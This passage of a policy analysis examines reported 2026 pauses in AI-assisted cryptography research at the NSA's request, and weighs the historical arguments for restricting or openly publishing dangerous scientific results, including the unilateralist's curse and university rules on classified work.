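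This was delayed disclosure with prompt outside review, and the public could read both the claim and the reviewers' assessment. But the review set off rumours. Before publication, people noticed the group's new website, which had a list of eminent cryptographers and a notice that a statement was coming, and some took it as a sign of disaster. If a permanent group issued statements regularly, including on minor results, people would infer less from signs that it was preparing one.

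The December findings affected cryptography in use. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods immediately, and eight technology companies urged everyone else to move quickly. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current systems. They said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and would not give the exact dates of discovery.

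Without the dates, outsiders can't check for delays as they can with Project Zero's reports, so they can't tell whether the companies and the government warned the public after two weeks or five months.

Leaving out the algorithm's name probably protected less than leaving out the method. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed, and that on 2 December he told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common form of encryption, could be at risk. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) notes that *The New York Times* had identified elliptic curves as an area of concern by 7 December. Within a week, an attacker could therefore guess roughly where to look, but defenders with limited staff had no official word on which systems to replace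 first.

### The pauses and the NSA's proposals

On 6 December Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Its two anonymous sources said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, lists three rules that the agency was considering and had shared with the companies:

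- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers with AI.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intended these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, how the government would impose them, or which agency would police them. It was also unclear how the NSA would enforce the rule on clearances. Governments often require clearances for private employees who do secret government work, but they have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

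The legal question may not arise while companies comply with government requests, because a judge can't assess an order that was never issued. A company that depends on the government for contracts and export licences has reasons to comply.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks going back to the summer. The companies told officials that they had not cracked encryption but might plausibly do so with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei confirms that the administration asked for a pause but found it unclear whether every company had agreed, so Reuters' account of three pauses is not certain.

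A clearance rule could stop work for far longer than the pauses have, since contractors wait about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other said the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who would then be barred from reading it.

Companies have already begun to limit how customers use their models for cryptography research. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, quotes new rules from Anthropic that forbid people to use Claude to develop better ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The rules apply even to customers vetted for security work. Anthropic expects them to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models, but acknowledges that they may block some legitimate work on new ciphers and number theory. A small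 number of cryptographers could account for most of the blocked sessions, so the average may understate the effect on specialists.

These limits also make the NSA's position much stronger than it was in 1981. Inman had to persuade professors one at a time, and any of them could refuse and keep working with pencil and paper. If a few American companies own the best tools for the work, an agreement with those companies would affect every researcher who relies on those tools.

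On 8 December, the NSA said publicly that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was working with the companies to defend them against foreign spies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the statement as an apparent reply to the reports of restrictions. The agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial could be true even if it had, because a company can stop work on one subject while its technology advances in others.

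The NSA had been more open about wanting access. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). He was discussing the government's voluntary testing programme, which covers more than cryptography.

### Who should control the results

Sam Altman of OpenAI accepts government control of this research. He told a podcast that encryption was a special case because the state has such a strong interest in it, and that officials were right to decide how the work proceeds and "who sees what when". His reason is serious, since a method for reading the world's bank traffic or military messages would be dangerous whoever had it. But it makes a clearer case for giving officials a say than for any of the three proposals, and it leaves open who would check the officials' decisions.

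Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, wrote *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). In it, she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous results cautiously, to allow time for repairs, but she objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. She argues that ciphers become trustworthy through open attack and criticism, and that nobody can assume mathematical ideas will stay within one country or a handful of companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

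Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement the day before Reuters reported that both had stopped such research. The companies may have been signalling disagreement with the pause, though they did not mention it.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies can do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He also distrusts the agency's double role as code-breaker and defender. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes him as saying that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". If the NSA learned of a weakness in a cipher used by both Americans and a rival government, its code-breakers would want to keep the weakness quiet, while its defenders would want Americans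 to stop using the cipher.

History only partly supports Soghoian's first point. In 1974 IBM's designers knew of a powerful technique, differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request while they strengthened a new US standard against it. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in about 1990, so a secret in mathematics can last about sixteen years. Meanwhile, designers who didn't know about it produced ciphers that it later broke. AI has probably made such a long secret much less likely. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months. Their statement leaves open whether they found the same ones, but if they did, the rediscovery rate is high.

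Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, argues that if fewer people are allowed to look for weaknesses, more will remain for criminals and foreign governments to use. He supports open research but wants researchers to report what they find through responsible disclosure, so he does not oppose every delay. He also cites the damage the NSA did to its own credibility. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed the agency's secret influence over Dual_EC_DRBG, a federal standard for generating random numbers that the government later withdrew.

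The Clipper Chip and the random-number standard give cryptographers good reason to distrust the NSA's advice. They are weaker evidence on whether researchers should withhold an attack, because in both cases the government was trying to make encryption easier for itself to read. Castro's argument from safety in numbers also depends on how fast people can fix the weaknesses researchers find. Publishing a weakness in a little-used cipher helps almost everyone, but a working attack on a cipher that protects most websites could help attackers before anyone can fix the flaw.

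### The reported measures and the four controls

The NSA's reported requests and proposals, together with the companies' own restrictions, contain some of the controls in an incomplete form.

| Control | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Absent from the reported measures | The NSA would see significant findings, but no report mentions plans registered in advance |
| Milestone gates | Unknown | Work has reportedly stopped, but neither the companies nor the NSA have published a threshold for stopping or a condition for resuming |
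| Delayed disclosure | Present, with no end date | The companies are withholding the algorithms' names, their methods and the dates of discovery |
| Outside review | Partly present | Government officials have the December findings; whether independent cryptographers have checked them is unknown |

Registration would be useful here even though a working attack can be verified without it. Suppose a company tests its model on 30 ciphers and reports breaking two. If it listed all 30 beforehand and searched each one properly, the failed attempts are some evidence that the other 28 are secure. Under a rule that covers only significant findings, those failures could go unreported, and people need that evidence when choosing a replacement for a broken cipher.

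The pause has no set condition for resuming work, so a cautious official can always ask for another month. The NSA and the companies could agree, for example, that a company may resume research on a cipher once it has moved its models to more secure computers and a named group has approved the plan.

The NSA is outside the companies and doesn't depend on their success, so it meets part of the test for an outside reviewer. It also has more relevant expertise than almost anyone else. But it has a direct interest in the results because it can use an attack to read other countries' messages. The 1981 plan dealt with that interest by giving the agency only two of the five seats on the disputes committee and leaving the final decision to the author. The reported proposals include no comparable committee and no deadline for the NSA to return a finding after its first look.

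## The arguments over academic freedom and national security

George Davida opposed the NSA's 1981 review plan mainly because he expected it to make ciphers worse. Many academics also object to such plans on principle, because they regard academic freedom as a right. Academic freedom is the freedom of university teachers and researchers to choose their questions and to publish and teach what they find.

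Academic freedom has limits. *FAQs on Academic Freedom*, from the American Association of University Professors, explains that faculty must follow professional ethics, that colleagues may judge whether their work is competent, and that a department can decide together what its courses cover. A biologist who ignores safety rules therefore can't use academic freedom as a defense. The right also belongs only to faculty, so an OpenAI employee who wants to publish a result can't claim it against OpenAI. Many of the people who now do the most sensitive AI research are unprotected by it for the same reason.

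Universities claim the freedom to govern themselves without outside direction. UNESCO's *Recommendation Concerning the Status of Higher Education Teaching Personnel* (1997) calls this autonomy "the institutional form of academic freedom", but says universities must not use it as a pretext to limit their staff's rights. A university's freedom can conflict with that of its staff. After the attacks of September 2001, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned down a $400,000 computer science grant from the NSA, according to Times Higher Education. MIT was exercising its freedom, but the decision left any computer scientist there who wanted the money with fewer choices.

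It also matters whether a researcher accepts a limit or has it imposed. Someone who signs a contract that lets a sponsor read drafts has agreed to a restriction, unlike an inventor who receives a secrecy order. But consent means less when the alternatives are poor, as when a young researcher's only funding offer includes a review clause. The AAUP counts agreements that let a company review findings before publication among the threats to academic freedom, even though universities sign them voluntarily.

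### The case for restriction

The case for restricting a particular result rests on four premises:

1. The result would help attackers more than defenders.
2. Somebody can recognise this before publication.
3. Withholding the result buys time that defenders can use.
4. That time is worth the cost to science.

All four have to be true for the case to hold. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each, and treats them as independent, should be about 41 per cent confident of the case (0.8⁴).

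The best-known objection to withholding research is that it helps attackers more than defenders. The objection comes from computer security, where researchers argue that attackers probably know about a flaw already and that defenders can't fix what they haven't heard of. After OpenAI held back GPT-2, several teams used this argument to justify releasing similar language models. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reply that this argument relies on facts about software that often don't hold elsewhere. In their account, attackers gain little from publication if they would have found the result anyway or lack the skill to use it, and defenders gain little if no good defence exists or if it is too hard to put into wide use.

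Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Lock flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, one building at a time. Nuclear technology favours attackers even more, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb without helping its neighbour build a shelter.

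Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse is more like a flaw in a lock than a flaw in software, because it exploits social habits. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by their voices. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They wrote before AI agents could find software flaws in large numbers. Defenders should have the advantage with such flaws, but only if maintainers can patch them fast enough, and few of the flaws that Anthropic has reported have known patches.

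**Recognising the danger before publication.** Critics object that nobody has a usable definition of a dangerous result. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), an MIT faculty committee's report, found no consistent meaning for "sensitive" information and advised the university to keep refusing sponsors who wanted to check results for such information. Vague labels also spread. The AAUP's *Academic Freedom and National Security in a Time of Crisis* (2003) cites a 1997 count of at least 52 different protective markings on unclassified US government information. When a 1984 directive called for protecting "sensitive but unclassified" material, congressional auditors warned that it might cover flight safety and monetary policy.

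A narrow test is the best reply. Dale Corson's panel proposed one in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It would leave university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and the research concerns production methods.
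- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If the test were applied to China instead of the Soviet Union, many AI methods would meet the condition on speed, but the condition on sources would rule out restricting anything that Chinese laboratories already know. The test is less useful for unexpected results, because it classifies technologies rather than individual findings. Even research meant for defence can be hard to classify. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that writes fake news and can also detect it. When its developers used the detector to filter Grover's articles, those that passed were harder to catch, so an attacker could use a public detector to pick out such articles.

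Researchers often say that withholding a result is pointless because another team will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this reason aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every team can use the same excuse. That is good advice for a conference writing rules for everyone, but less persuasive for a team that knows a rival's paper will appear next week regardless.

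Another objection is that the most capable attackers, such as intelligence agencies, can make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that publication matters most to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. A criminal gang, for example, might need a paper on training AI agents to break into water plants, even if a spy agency may not. Which attackers benefit also depends on what is published. Code helps the less skilled most, because experts can often rebuild it from the paper, while an original insight can help experts too. Publishing the idea but withholding the code may therefore delay gangs but have very little effect on how soon states can use the result.

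**Harm to science.** Corson's panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. It argued that American strength depended on doing good research quickly, and that controls would slow discovery, weaken the training of students and raise companies' costs. But a lead in research doesn't always provide a defence, since a country that leads the world in designing viruses can still suffer an epidemic. The harm to science also depends on how much the government restricts. Holding back a few attack methods for 90 days would do little harm, while vetting every AI paper would do a great deal.

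The panel argued that these harms were real but did not measure them, and counting papers would not be enough to do so. After 2001, US law barred people from certain countries from handling listed pathogens and tightened laboratory security. The AAUP observed in 2003 that university laboratories were pressing ahead anyway, and thought money was enough to explain it. Federal spending on biodefence programmes had risen from about $50 million in 2001 to an estimated $1.5 billion for 2004. Someone who looked only at total output could conclude that the rules had done no harm. A fairer test would compare papers per dollar, and papers written with foreign colleagues, with those in a similar field that had no such rules. Rapid growth in AI spending could hide similar harm today.

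Since the harms are uncertain, much depends on who has the burden of proof. The AAUP would require the government to show that a threat is real, that the restriction would be effective against it and that no milder measure would be enough. Officials may reply that publishing their evidence of a threat would make the threat worse. Outside reviewers with security clearances could examine that evidence, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

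### When each group decides alone

Even researchers who weigh all four premises conscientiously may make bad decisions as a group. Suppose ten groups discover the same dangerous method. All of them want to do good, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how a dangerous method can be published even when no group acts selfishly. Let V be the true value to society of publishing, which is negative for a dangerous method. Each group estimates V with an independent random error and publishes if its estimate is positive. The chance that a given group publishes a dangerous method by mistake is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that the error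 is at most x. Any one group can publish, so the most optimistic group in effect decides for everyone, and the chance that at least one of N groups publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a single group has about a 16 per cent chance of publishing by mistake, but the chance that at least one of four groups does so is about 50 per cent.

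The calculation overstates the danger if the groups tend to make the same mistakes. Ten teams that all rely on one risk assessment will probably be right or wrong together, so the chance of publication stays closer to 5 per cent.

A vote requiring six of the ten groups to agree before publication would cut the chance of a wrong decision to about three in a million, if the groups' errors were independent. But the groups would have to find one another and discuss the method, which could spread the secret. Groups that can't talk can demand stronger reasons before they act. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial initiatives are equally likely, a group that knows of one other should act only if its estimate of the value is above 0.54. If it knows of three others, the threshold rises to 1.

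Scientists have sometimes jointly restricted their own research. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975. AI companies would find such restraint harder because they compete for customers and work in several countries. National laws can't fully solve the problem, since the most permissive country's laws may then set the effective limit for every country.

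### When one authority decides for everyone

Giving the decision to a single authority creates the opposite danger, that a safe and useful discovery will be kept secret. Suppose ten groups independently make such a discovery, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly withholding it. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If one office with the same error rate decides for all of them, the chance is 20 per cent.

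Committees don't necessarily do better. If each of ten reviewers can veto a paper, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one, they will block about 40 per cent of safe papers. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and compare it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A majority vote protects against both blocking safe papers and releasing dangerous ones.

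Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may favour people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they suggest that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the harmful ones. They also think scientists today have more reason to act alone than scientists in earlier centuries did, because prizes go to whoever publishes first.

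*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, argues that dissenters already face lawsuits, lost funding and missed promotions, so a rule of deference would only slow progress further. Its author accepts the need for caution with weapons technology, but thinks the dangers there are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are a minor factor. This argument is less convincing for AI, where METR and Anthropic have disagreed about whether models had crossed a warning threshold. One reader of the essay proposed a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," in which researchers would argue freely for publication but let the group decide.

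### The case for openness

Supporters of openness argue that many critics find errors that a few would miss, that secrecy protects powerful institutions from scrutiny, and that restrictions drive talented people away. A dispute over missile defence illustrates the first two arguments.

In 1998 a Pentagon office asked for a review of software that was supposed to tell enemy warheads from decoys. A former employee of TRW, the contractor that made it, had sued the company for exaggerating how well the software worked. Two of the five reviewers came from Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs. The reviewers' secret report, finished in January 1999, was meant for about a dozen readers. The Justice Department then decided not to join the lawsuit. In 2001 Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had seen only a censored version, alleged that the report was fraudulent. An MIT inquiry did not find misconduct,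 but it left six questions open and recommended a full investigation.

MIT chose outside investigators who had security clearances. In May 2003 the Missile Defense Agency refused to let them see any classified documents, saying their work wasn't essential to a classified programme. According to *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006), the refusal halted the investigation, and MIT was still trying to settle the matter in October 2005. This left Postol unable to test his charge and the two accused scientists unable to clear their names. The agency may have had sound security reasons, but it was also deciding who could examine a review of its own programme.

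Secrecy can also make the public less safe. The AAUP points to China's suppression of the full extent of the SARS outbreak, which made the epidemic worse. Open publication lets critics look for errors but doesn't guarantee that anyone will, as Navaie's small sample of alignment papers suggests.

The argument that restrictions drive away talent has the most mixed support. Corson's panel noted that American universities attracted many of the world's best minds and that students learned by taking part in research. Students and foreign researchers have the most to lose from restrictions. But secrecy doesn't always repel good scientists. During the Second World War, MIT's Radiation Laboratory developed radar under complete secrecy, and its staff grew from a planned 50 to nearly 4,000. The staff had an urgent cause and a reasonable hope that the secrecy would end. The laboratory later published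 much of what it had learned in 28 volumes that a generation of engineers learned from.

### Universities and classified work

MIT no longer allows classified research on its campus. In 2002, Chan and colleagues recommended keeping that rule and said no student should need a security clearance to write a thesis. Professors who want to do secret work can go to Lincoln Laboratory or another site off campus, and their committee proposed that MIT hold these professors' clearances for them. The university's rules at the time allowed exceptions with the provost's approval, but MIT had granted none since 1975.

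Other universities have set different limits on classified research. Harvard's rules prohibited it in 1985, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985). Under the University of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* policy, researchers obtain their own clearances for secret projects elsewhere, and any related activity on campus must stay open. Carnegie Mellon has a separate Software Engineering Institute. In 2003, the Universities of Colorado, Michigan and Virginia allowed classified work case by case. The AAUP guessed that year that researchers at about two dozen universities did such work.

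A separate laboratory keeps secrecy out of classrooms and theses while letting the university contribute to defence. But the university is then responsible for work that most of its faculty can't examine. In the missile dispute, MIT had a duty to investigate its employees but needed the Pentagon's permission to do so.

A strict openness rule can also exclude milder arrangements. In the invented study of industrial software, reviewers chosen by the funder could withhold the method after the planned publication date. MIT's *Research Policy and Research Support* rules out restrictive clauses that would jeopardise its research environment, except in rare cases. An MIT team would probably need special permission for that study, or have to move it off campus, even though none of it is classified.

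### How far the four controls meet the objections

| Objection | Do the controls meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recognise danger in advance | They reduce it | Reviewers can look again at each milestone, but one surprising result may reveal the hazard all at once |
| Another team will publish anyway | They leave it untouched | A delay binds only the teams that accept it |
| Secret work hides errors | They reduce it | Reviewers can repeat the analysis, but a few people will miss things that a whole field might catch |
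| Secrecy protects institutions from embarrassment | They reduce it, if reviewers have a firm right of access | In the missile dispute, clearances were no help without that right |
| One optimistic group can publish for all | They reduce it among groups that share a review process | Groups outside the process can still act alone |
| An authority may suppress safe work | They reduce it | Release dates and appeals make a wrong decision easier to reverse |
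| Restrictions drive away talent | They leave it largely untouched | Vetting, paperwork and late publication remain, and can make the problem worse |

The controls largely avoid the objection from academic freedom if researchers adopt them by choice and can still publish when reviewers disagree. Corson's panel took this approach to the few projects that needed limits short of classification. A funding agency would have 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. The agency would also have to regularly count its restrictions so that outsiders could see whether they were becoming more common.

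Leaving the decision to publish with researchers preserves their freedom, but it also lets one overconfident team release a method that every other team has decided to withhold. A binding review could stop that team, but researchers who regard publication as a right would object to it even if the procedure were fair. Wrongly publishing a flaw that the maker can patch within weeks does limited harm, which is a good reason to leave that choice with the author. The case for a binding decision is strongest for information such as a tested recipe for a pandemic virus, because one mistaken release could kill a great many people.
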